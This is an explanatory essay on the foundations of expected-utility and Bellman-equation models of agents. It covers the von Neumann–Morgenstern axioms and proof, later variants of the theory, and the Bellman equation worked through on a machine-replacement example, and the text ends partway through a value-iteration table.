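# Justifying expected-utility and Bellman-equation models of agents

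## What does it mean to model an agent as an expected-utility maximiser?

Expected utility theory is a model of how an agent chooses when it does not know what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal, or a computer program. The model assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The agent takes the option with the highest total. Economists use the theory to explain why people buy insurance, and philosophers use it as a standard of rational choice. Designers of learning systems use a version that covers many steps in time, built around an equation from the mathematician Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s.

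People have defended the model on quite different grounds, and those grounds do not stand or fall together. Sorting them out takes some vocabulary.

### A single choice

A driver can take the motorway or the back road to work. The motorway usually takes 20 minutes, but on one day in five a queue makes the trip take 60. The back road always takes 30 minutes.

An *outcome* is a way things might turn out, described fully enough to include whatever the agent cares about, such as arriving after 60 minutes and missing the morning meeting. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, whether or not money is at stake. The motorway is a lottery with a 0.8 chance of a 20-minute trip and a 0.2 chance of a 60-minute one, and the back road is a lottery with only one possible outcome. A *preference relation* ranks lotteries, and A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The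 driver strictly prefers the back road if she ranks it at least as high as the motorway but not the other way round. She is indifferent if she ranks each at least as high as the other.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that their expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. Suppose the driver's function gives 10 to the 20-minute trip, 9 to the 30-minute trip and 0 to the 60-minute one. The *expected utility* of a lottery L is

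EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

the sum, over all outcomes o, of each outcome's probability times its utility. The motorway scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the back road scores 9, so she takes the back road. The motorway is quicker on average (28 minutes against 30), but minutes are not what she is maximising. Missing the meeting costs her far more than ten spare minutes are worth.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry without the umbrella, 5 for carrying it and 0 for getting wet, taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking it has an expected utility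 of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theory also doesn't require utility to be selfish, so someone may assign a high utility to a stranger's good fortune.

### Choices over time

Most agents act more than once. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeating cycle in which an agent observes something and then acts. The resulting sequence of observations and actions is called a *history*. For example, the driver might see a clear road, stay on the motorway, see brake lights ahead and leave at the next junction. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as leaving the motorway whenever the signs show a delay of more than 15 minutes. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history, so choosing a policy amounts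 to choosing a lottery whose outcomes are whole histories.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a more structured model of the same situation. It has five parts.

| Part | What it is | For the driver |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent's present situation, as the model describes it | At junction 4, in slow traffic |
| Action | Something the agent can do in that state | Leave the motorway |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and action | A 70% chance of finding the side road clear |
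| Reward | A number for a single step | −5 for a stretch that takes five minutes |
| Discount factor | The number γ that multiplies value arriving one step later | With daily steps and γ = 0.9, a treat worth 10 today counts as 9 if it comes tomorrow |

In an MDP, a "state" is the situation the agent is in, whereas in decision theory a "state of the world" is something outside the agent's control, such as rain. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so at junction 4 in slow traffic, the driver faces the same chances however she got there. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on each of three days comes to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The Bellman equation breaks this sum into single steps by setting the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the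 next state.

### Two separate claims

Saying that a Bellman equation describes an agent's goals is a stronger claim than saying that the agent maximises expected utility. The expected-utility claim requires only that some utility function fits the agent's ranking of lotteries, including lotteries over whole histories. The Bellman claim also requires that the utility of a history breaks up into rewards, one per step, each depending only on that step's transition. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward has a utility function over histories, namely the discounted sum of rewards, but not every utility function over histories can be written as such a sum.

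Suppose the driver hates going home the way she came. She can rank every possible day's driving consistently, and a utility function over whole days may fit her perfectly. But the value of taking the coast road in the evening depends on which route she took in the morning, so it can't be captured by a single number unless the state also records the morning's route.

Bowling and colleagues show that, given the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), a modeller can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step brings. That reward may depend on the entire history, though, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. To obtain a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest transition, they add a fifth axiom about how preferences between two alternatives behave when the same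 step comes before each.

In addition to its assumption about the agent's preferences, the MDP assumes that the world's past affects its future only through the present state. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, presents both assumptions as ways of keeping the task manageable. With 100 possible states at each of ten moments, there are 100¹⁰ possible histories, each needing its own probability. If each state depends only on the one before, and the chances are the same at every step, a table of 100 × 100 transition probabilities and a list of starting probabilities are enough. If the value of a history is a discounted sum over its states, 100 numbers and a discount factor replace a separate utility for every history. These are good reasons for an engineer to build the model this way, but they are not evidence that anyone values histories as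 discounted sums.

### From gambling to reinforcement learning

The theory grew out of arguments about the fair price of a bet. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens considered a game in which one player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player wins the contents of the hand they pick. He valued the game at its average payoff, five shillings. As Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, most scholars in the field accepted this rule until Nicolaus Bernoulli found a game for which it gave an implausible value. In the version that Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins one écu if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds half an écu to the average, so the average is infinite, yet no sensible person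 would pay a fortune to play.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his answer in 1738, in a paper translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. Bernoulli thought that a very poor man holding a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, but that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. He reasoned that a thing's utility depends on who is getting it, even though its price is the same for everyone. He proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. By his formula, the ticket is worth about 3,580 ducats to someone who owns 1,000, and about 9,540 to someone who owns 100,000.

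The same formula explained why people buy insurance. Suppose a merchant in St Petersburg is shipping in goods worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and the only insurance available costs 800 rubles. Without it he loses 500 rubles on average, so under Huygens's rule he should never buy it. Under Bernoulli's rule he should buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles.

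Economists took up the theory only in the 1870s, and by the early 1940s few of them still supported it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it in 1944. Whereas Bernoulli had derived choices from utilities, they started from preferences among lotteries and proved that, if those preferences satisfy their axioms, some utility function represents them. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to cases where the probabilities are not given. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) names Milton Friedman, Savage and Jacob Marschak as early supporters and Paul Samuelson as a severe critic at first. The theory then dominated the economics of risk until the 1990s. Experiments have since weakened its standing as a description of people, but economists still rely on it in finance and game theory. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia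 of Philosophy, 2022) calls it the prevailing account of instrumental rationality (taking the right means to one's ends).

Bellman came to the subject in the summer of 1949, while consulting at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the US Air Force. A colleague suggested that he study decisions made in several stages. He named the work "dynamic programming" and, according to MacTutor's *Richard Ernest Bellman*, first published on it in 1952. In the memoirs that Dreyfus excerpts in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman recalls being struck that the solution to such a problem was "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do", or a policy. Economists met the method early. Econometrica's *Volume 22, Issue 1* (1954) has a paper by Bellman on dynamic programming, starting on page 37, directly after the translation of Bernoulli's paper on pages 23 to 36.

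Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn to act in ways that collect reward, combines the two lines of work. Richard Sutton, one of its founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum over time of a single numerical signal. The expectation goes back to the Bernoullis' problem, and the sum over time to Bellman's.

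### Something inside the agent, or only "as if"

The claim that the driver maximises expected utility can be read in two ways. The internal reading is that something inside her holds utilities and works out the totals, while the "as if" reading is only that her choices match those of an imaginary agent that does so. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, calls these the realist and constructivist views of utility. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, draw much the same distinction between mental states that really exist and mere redescriptions of behaviour.

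The internal reading comes in stronger and weaker forms. The driver might have desires of definite strength and still choose by habit, without adding anything up. The theory does not require her to calculate because, as *Bounded Rationality* points out, it concerns which acts an agent chooses, not how the agent chooses them. If working out whether to turn left or right takes time, turning the better way without calculating even has a higher expected utility than stopping to work it out.

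An observer needs to see the driver's choices to support the "as if" reading. He would watch her on ordinary mornings, find a utility function that fits her choices, and then check whether it predicts what she does when roadworks add ten minutes to the back road. He needs this check because the claim also covers choices she has not yet faced.

The internal reading needs more than evidence from choices, since different machinery can produce the same choices. Thoma stresses that a representation theorem, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, shows only that an agent *can* be represented as maximising expected utility, and that other representations may fit equally well. For example, an agent could cube the expected utility of each option, giving the motorway 512 and the back road 729, and pick the option with the highest cube. It would agree with an expected-utility maximiser about every lottery,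 yet the quantity it maximises is not an expectation. Evidence about the process might distinguish the two. For people, this includes what they report about their reasons, how their bodies respond and what their brains are doing, while for a satnav, an engineer can read the code.

Scholars disagree about whether economists should care about the difference between the internal and behavioural readings. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List answer that sciences often acquire new kinds of evidence, and that a theory's content can go beyond its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up to support theories about how people lived. This reply rebuts the idea that the internal reading is meaningless, but leaves open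 whether that reading is true of anyone. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the internal reading for describing agents but holds that normative work needs the behavioural one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends a behavioural interpretation of preference even for those who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires.

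The choice of reading changes what the theory can require of people. On the "as if" reading, a driver whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function, so it makes no sense to tell her to maximise its expected value. She can only be advised to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. On the internal reading, she still has desires and beliefs of various strengths, and she can fail to choose the option with the highest expected utility given those desires and beliefs.

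### Normative, descriptive and pragmatic justification

A *normative* justification for the model is an argument that rational agents must fit it. A *descriptive* justification is an argument that real agents do fit it. A *pragmatic* justification is an argument that the model is useful for some purpose, even where it is false, as in Friedman's defence of "as if" models in economics. A pragmatic justification requires less than the "as if" reading, under which the agent's choices must still match the model.

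The driver can accept the model as a standard without behaving as it describes. On Sunday she thinks it over and agrees that, given how much the meeting matters, she ought to take the back road. On Monday she joins the motorway out of habit. Moscati gives a similar case of a man who agrees that a five-euro lottery ticket is not worth buying but buys it anyway. Such lapses do not refute the normative claim. Nor would a town full of drivers who fitted the model exactly show that a driver who departed from it was irrational.

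Suppose a traffic planner wants to know how many cars will leave the motorway if the toll goes up. If some drivers stay on it by mistake and roughly as many leave it by mistake, an expected-utility model will be wrong about many individual drivers but close to right about the total. The model then fails as a description of each driver but succeeds pragmatically, because the planner needs only the total.

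Thoma allows that expected utility theory could be a good account of what makes a choice rational but a bad guide to making one, if people do better with simple rules of thumb. For example, a satnav that compared every route under every possible pattern of traffic might still be computing when the driver's meeting started.

The Bellman claim needs to be put through the same tests separately. The driver who hates going home the way she came may satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But a planner who models her with a fixed reward for each minute on the road, and no record of her morning route, could still predict her evening route wrongly.

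## How do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms yield a utility function?

So far, nothing justifies the driver's utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for trips of 20, 30 and 60 minutes. An observer who watched her choose between trips of known length would learn only that she prefers shorter ones. Utilities of 10, 2 and 0 would fit those choices equally well, but they would make the motorway her best option. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held early in the twentieth century that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If they were right, the advice to maximise expected utility would be empty, because the best option would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

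The observer can solve this by offering her gambles. She chooses between the 30-minute trip for certain and a gamble between the 20-minute and 60-minute trips, and the observer varies the odds until she has no preference. If this happens at a 0.9 chance of the 20-minute trip, the 30-minute trip is nine-tenths of the way up the scale from worst to best. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and von Neumann later published a simpler version.

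Reading off the 0.9 in this way assumes that she ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the claim in dispute. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions her preferences must meet for the procedure to work, and stated them without mentioning utility.

### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be any lotteries, and let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. L ≻ M means that the agent strictly prefers L to M, and L ~ M means that she is indifferent between them.

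| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | The agent can rank any two lotteries, though she may rank them equal |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Her rankings of pairs fit together into a single order |
| Independence | For 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N | Mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, never changes which she prefers |
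| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between |

Someone violates completeness if she has no view on whether it would be better for two more people to become literate or for two more to reach the age of sixty, an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She is not indifferent, because then she would judge the options equally good, and a small improvement to either would make her prefer it. How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, and she has to choose, she satisfies the axiom automatically. If it is a judgement about which option is better, she may fail to satisfy the axiom because she hasn't made that judgement.

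Transitivity excludes preferences that go round in a circle. The philosopher John Broome imagined a man called Maurice who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather go to Rome than to the mountains, because the mountains frighten him. Offered the mountains or home, however, he would pick the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. No set of numbers can fit him, since home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher one than the mountains, and the mountains a higher one than home. (The usual complaint about such cycles is that a trader could use them as a money pump.)

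Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, retold in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, shows what independence excludes. She would slightly rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a coin for it, because that is fairer. Mixing "Ben gets it" half and half with itself changes nothing, while mixing it half and half with "Abbie gets it" produces the coin toss. Since she prefers giving the treat to Ben over giving it to Abbie, independence requires her to prefer giving it to Ben over tossing the coin, but she prefers the coin toss. The best-known violations occur in choices between money lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

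Levin (2006) points out in *Choice under Uncertainty* that independence has no counterpart in the ordinary theory of consumer choice. A shopper may prefer two Cokes to two Twinkies without preferring two Cokes and a Twinkie to one Coke and two Twinkies, because foods can go well or badly together. The prizes in a lottery can't interact like this, since the winner gets only one of them. This is the intuitive case for the axiom, and the mother's preferences challenge it because, for her, how good it is that Ben won the treat depends on whether Abbie might have won it.

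To violate continuity, someone would have to regard an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, was worth taking. Levin's example uses ten dollars, nothing, and death. If someone prefers a certain ten dollars to nothing, but prefers nothing to any gamble between ten dollars and death, then no probability of death makes the gamble exactly as good as nothing. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of death makes it worse than nothing, and removing that chance makes it better. Many people say they feel this way about death. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, despite the small risk of being killed.

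### The proof

Levin and *Decision Making under Risk* (MIT OpenCourseWare) both prove the theorem for a finite list of outcomes, and three outcomes are enough to show each step. Suppose a raffle can give the agent a restaurant dinner (A), a cinema ticket (B) or nothing (C), and she prefers A to B and B to C.

We first fix the ends of the utility scale. Given completeness and transitivity, a finite list of outcomes has a best and a worst member. If the agent is indifferent between those two, she is indifferent among all the outcomes, and we can assign each a utility of 0. Otherwise, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Here u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

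Next, let Y(p) be the lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. These lotteries can serve as a yardstick only if a higher p is always better, which independence guarantees. For example, Y(0.8) and Y(0.6) both include a 0.6 chance of the dinner and a 0.2 chance of nothing. The remaining 0.2 chance goes to the dinner in Y(0.8) and to nothing in Y(0.6). By independence, the shared part cannot affect the ranking, so the agent must prefer Y(0.8).

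Continuity then implies that, for every other outcome, some p makes Y(p) exactly as good. There is only one such p, because the agent is never indifferent between different points on the yardstick. That p becomes the outcome's utility. For example, if the agent finds the cinema ticket as good as a 0.7 chance of the dinner and a 0.3 chance of nothing, then u(B) = 0.7.

The last step reduces each lottery to a single number. Let M be a lottery with a 0.2 chance of the dinner, a 0.5 chance of the ticket and a 0.3 chance of nothing. Since the agent is indifferent between the ticket and Y(0.7), by independence we can replace the ticket in M with Y(0.7) without making M better or worse. The 0.5 chance of the ticket becomes a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the dinner and a 0.15 chance of nothing. In total, the agent has a 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55 chance of the dinner and a 0.45 chance of nothing, so M is as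 good as Y(0.55).

An even chance of the dinner or nothing is already on the yardstick, at Y(0.50), so she must prefer M, even if nobody has ever asked her to compare the two. If the ticket had been worth less than a 0.6 chance of the dinner to her, she would have had to prefer the even chance.

With more outcomes, the same swap is made one outcome at a time, and transitivity connects the original lottery to the final one. If a lottery L gives outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of the best outcome after all the swaps is

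p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

which is the expected utility of L. Since more chance of the best outcome is always better, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

The converse is easier to prove. Anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies all four axioms, because any two numbers can be compared, "at least as large as" is transitive, a shared component adds the same amount to both sides, and a weighted average of two numbers can take any value between them. An agent who breaks even one axiom therefore has no utility function on the "as if" reading.

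Independence fixes an exchange rate between the probabilities of different outcomes. For the raffle player, moving ten percentage points of probability from nothing to the ticket is worth as much as moving seven from nothing to the dinner, however likely the rest of the lottery is to pay out. On a diagram with the probabilities of two outcomes along the axes, the lines connecting equally good lotteries are therefore straight and parallel. Completeness, transitivity and continuity alone would still give a number for every lottery, but the lines could curve, and the number would not in general be an expectation.

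### What the numbers mean

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the worst and best outcomes can have any two utilities, provided the best outcome has the higher one. Once these are fixed, the ticket's utility must lie 70 per cent of the way from the lower number to the higher. If getting nothing has utility 20 and the dinner has utility 40, the ticket has utility 34. The two lotteries then have expected utilities of 31 and 30 instead of 0.55 and 0.50, and their ranking is unchanged. In general, two functions u and v represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when v = au + b for some positive a and some b. This property is called uniqueness up to positive affine transformation.

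Other changes to the utilities can reverse a preference while keeping the outcomes in the same order, as they did for the walker with the umbrella. For example, squaring the raffle player's original utilities would lower M's score to 0.445 and leave the even chance at 0.50.

The ratio of two utilities has no meaning because it depends on the scale. The ticket's utility is 70 per cent of the dinner's on one scale and 85 per cent on the other. The ratio of two utility differences is meaningful because it is the same on both scales, where the step from ticket to dinner is three-sevenths of the step from nothing to ticket. Bowling and colleagues show how to express such comparisons in terms of preference alone. Saying that A is better than B by as much as C is better than D means that the agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. If the raffle also offered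 a coffee with a utility of 0.3, the step from nothing to coffee would equal the step from ticket to dinner. The agent would then be indifferent between a coin toss for dinner or nothing and a coin toss for a ticket or a coffee.

These differences show which trades between probabilities the agent will accept, not how strongly she feels about the outcomes, as *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay defending the theory, points out. Someone might enjoy the cinema exactly half as much as the dinner but, because she dislikes risk, want a 0.7 chance of the dinner before giving up a certain cinema ticket. Her utility for the ticket would still be 0.7.

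These utilities also can't be compared between people. Steele and Stefánsson imagine two people who rank all lotteries over three holidays the same way, although one would love the best holiday and the other merely finds it less bad than the rest. The same utility function represents both people's preferences. Assigning the best holiday a utility of 1 for each person is a convention, and it gives no reason to think that they would enjoy it equally.

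The observer does all the arithmetic in the proof, so the theorem by itself supports only the "as if" reading. If "utility" is just a name for the numbers that the proof extracted from the raffle player's preferences, M's higher expected utility doesn't explain why she prefers M. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the argument from the theorem to the claim that rational agents rank lotteries by expected utility. One premise is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms. Another is that the function the theorem supplies is the agent's true utility function. This second premise is true by definition if we define utility by von Neumann's method, but someone who thinks of utility as the strength of a desire has to argue for it.

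### What the theorem takes for granted

Besides the four axioms, the theorem assumes that each lottery comes with given probabilities and that the agent accepts them. This is reasonable in a casino, but much less so for Steele and Stefánsson's mountaineer, who is deciding whether to try for a summit and has weather statistics for the region but no agreed probability of a storm that day.

A second assumption is a fixed list of outcomes, each worth the same to the agent whichever lottery it comes from. The proof above also needs the list to be finite, and Levin notes that infinite lists require a further axiom. How outcomes are listed can determine whether preferences satisfy independence. The preferences of the mother with the treat no longer conflict with it if "Ben gets it after a fair toss" and "Ben gets it because I said so" are different outcomes, but the theorem provides no way to decide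 whether they are.

The proof also assumed that a lottery whose prize is another lottery is equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances, so a half chance of Y(0.7) became a 0.35 chance of the dinner. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a fifth axiom, reduction. MIT OpenCourseWare instead builds it in by defining a lottery as a probability distribution, and notes that this assumes the agent cares only about consequences and can work out the combined probabilities. The assumption fails for someone who enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw or gets the multiplication wrong. *Why you must maximize expected utility* defends the assumption that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, but admits that it is not a mild one.

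Finally, the agent must have preferences between all lotteries over the outcomes, including ones she will never face and some that nobody could offer. If she cares about peace in Syria and about being able to play the piano, she must rank peace against a lottery with a one-quarter chance of peace and a three-quarters chance of piano skills. Being offered such a choice would change her beliefs about the world, so her choice would be poor evidence of what she prefers now. If "preference" covered only choices an agent had actually made, nobody would satisfy completeness.

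### Deriving the probabilities as well

Savage's theorem replaces lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, so it does not require probabilities to be given. A person who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely, and Savage defined comparative belief by preferences of this kind. He proved that anyone who satisfies his six axioms ranks acts by expected utility. Her preferences then fit exactly one probability function, and they fix her utilities except for the zero point and the unit. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, serves the same purpose as the independence axiom by allowing her to ignore any state in which two acts lead to the same outcome.

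Savage counts every way of assigning outcomes to states as an act, and the agent must rank all of these acts. If one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, some act produces that outcome even when the weather is cold. Savage's states must also be independent of what the agent does. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use the length of her life as a state, because it depends on her decision.

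Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem in the 1960s, avoids both problems. It treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

The smoker can therefore let the chance of a long life depend on whether she quits, and she doesn't have to rank impossible combinations. But we can infer less about her beliefs from her preferences. Unless her preferences are unbounded, they may fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. One of the axioms, impartiality, also has little independent appeal, and Jeffrey conceded that it "is there because we need it".

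### Dropping completeness or continuity

Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962. In a remark quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), he called the completeness axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, because any two numbers can be compared. They can be represented by a set of utility functions, where the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility.

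Suppose that the raffle player is unsure how to compare the cinema ticket with the dinner, and that she prefers one option to another only when two utility functions both rank it higher. Both functions give the dinner 1 and nothing 0, but one gives the ticket 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4. The lottery M now scores 0.55 on the first and 0.40 on the second, so she has no preference between M and an even chance of the dinner. If she were indifferent between them, raising the chance of the dinner to 0.52 would make her prefer it to M, but she still has no preference. She prefers M to a 0.3 chance of the dinner, since both functions rank M higher. An agent with complete preferences would have a single break-even point for the ticket, but she has a range. She prefers the ticket to any chance of the dinner below 0.4, prefers any chance above 0.7 to the ticket, and has no ranking in between.

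*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) establishes representations of this kind for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, under various continuity conditions, and shows that the set of functions is essentially unique. It is only "essentially" unique because some functions can be added without changing the preferences represented, such as the average of the raffle player's two functions. Used by itself, that average would also give her a complete ranking that kept every strict preference she already has. Many decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without breaking the other axioms. But the set of functions does not determine what she should do when they disagree.

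Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent who satisfies the other three axioms, but not necessarily continuity, still maximises expected utility, except that each utility may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares lists lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry in which they differ. For the person who will accept no risk of death, the first entry could be −1 for death and 0 for everything else, and the second could be an amount of money. Ten dollars with a one-in-a-million chance of death then has an expected utility of about (−0.000001, 10), which ranks below (0, 0), the utility of declining, because its first entry is lower.

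The scale is also less fixed than before. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that preferences stay the same when each entry is rescaled by its own positive factor and shifted by a constant, or when multiples of earlier entries are added to later ones. Adding a later entry to an earlier one could change the ranking. Hausner's theorem does not determine how many entries are needed, but two are enough if, as Shakerinava and colleagues assume, there is one infinitely bad outcome and continuity holds among the rest.

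*Why you must maximize expected utility* accepts that preferences without continuity can be coherent but argues that they probably make little practical difference. Two options will rarely have exactly the same chance of the infinitely bad outcome, so the first entry will nearly always decide. Even when the chances look equal, the agent ought to keep checking for a tiny difference before thinking about money. She would then behave like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who cared only about avoiding the infinitely bad outcome. This argument is persuasive for someone estimating risks in an open-ended world, but less so for a model whose designer sets the probabilities. In one of the lexicographic MDPs that Shakerinava and colleagues describe, going left and going right from a certain state are exactly equally safe, so the second entry decides.

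## How does the Bellman equation turn a long-run goal into single choices?

An agent with a utility function over histories could, in principle, list every policy, calculate the expected utility of each and follow the best one. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, calls this the classical approach and objects that it is often impractical. Even a moderate number of steps makes the search very large, and chance makes it larger still, because a complete plan has to cover every possible course of events. He thought the difficulty came from demanding too much information, since an agent that knows what to do in its present situation does not yet need to know what it will do later.

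### The principle of optimality

Bellman built his method on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever state an agent starts in and whatever it does first, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decision leads to. Suppose the fastest route from the driver's home to her office passes through junction 4. The rest of that route must then be the fastest way from junction 4 to the office. If there were a faster way, she could take it from the junction and shorten her trip.

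This means she can plan backward from the office. If she knows the shortest time to the office from each junction she could reach next, she can add the time to reach that junction and pick the junction with the smallest total, without comparing whole routes.

### From a discounted sum to an equation

Let s be the present state, a an action, and π a policy that picks the action π(s) in state s. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of s under π, written V^π(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

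V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

Every term after the first contains γ, so we can take it outside a bracket:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)].

The bracket is another discounted sum of rewards, starting one step later. In an MDP the future depends on the past only through the present state, so once the agent has reached s′, the expected value of the bracket is V^π(s′). Averaging over the possible next states gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

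V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. With ten states, this is a set of ten linear equations in ten unknowns.

Now let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from s. By the principle of optimality, an agent that takes action a and lands in s′ can do no better from then on than V*(s′). Its only remaining problem is the choice of a, so

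V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)].

Stahl (2015) derives both equations by the same steps in *Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules*. The equations follow from the discounted sum and the Markov assumption by algebra alone, but further axioms are needed to guarantee that an agent's preferences fit such a sum.

### When to replace a machine

Bellman's classic 1957 study of these processes arose from a problem about replacing equipment (Pitis, 2019, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*). A small version of such a problem has two states, a good machine and a worn one. A good machine earns its owner 10 per period and has a 0.5 probability of being worn by the next. When the machine is worn, the owner can keep running it, which earns 4 and leaves it worn, or pay a net 5 to replace it and have a good machine next period.

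Take γ = 0.9 and suppose first that she always replaces a worn machine. The fixed-policy equations are

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(good) + 0.5 V(worn)]

V(worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(good),

and their solution is about 53.4 for a good machine and 43.1 for a worn one. If she runs a worn machine for ever instead, it is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 and so on, which comes to 40. To confirm that replacing is optimal, we need only check a single departure from it. Running the worn machine for one more period and then replacing it is worth 4 + 0.9 × 43.1 = 42.8, slightly less than 43.1.

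Replacing a worn machine costs the owner 9 now, since she pays 5 and gives up earnings of 4. In return, she starts the next period with a good machine instead of a worn one. At γ = 0.9 that advantage is worth 0.9 × (53.4 − 43.1), or about 9.3, which is slightly more than the cost, so she should replace the machine. At γ = 0.5 a good machine is worth 16 and a worn one 8, so the advantage is worth only 0.5 × (16 − 8) = 4, and she should run the worn machine. The two choices break even at γ = 6/7, or about 0.857.

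### Value iteration

The optimal equation has V* on both sides and includes a maximum, so we can't solve it like a system of linear equations. Bellman used successive approximation, which is called *value iteration* in this setting. We start with any guess for V*, put it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Starting from zero with γ = 0.9, the second round gives a good machine a value of 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 16.3.

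| Round | Good machine | Worn, if run | Worn, if replaced | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 4.00 | −5.00 | Run |
| 2 | 16.30 | 7.60 | 4.00 | Run |
| 3 | 20.76 | 10.84 | 9.67 | Run |
| 4 | 24.22 | 13.76 | 13.68 | Run |
| 5 | 27.09 | 16.38 | 16.80 | Replace |
| 6 | 29.75 | 19.12 | 19.38 | Replace |
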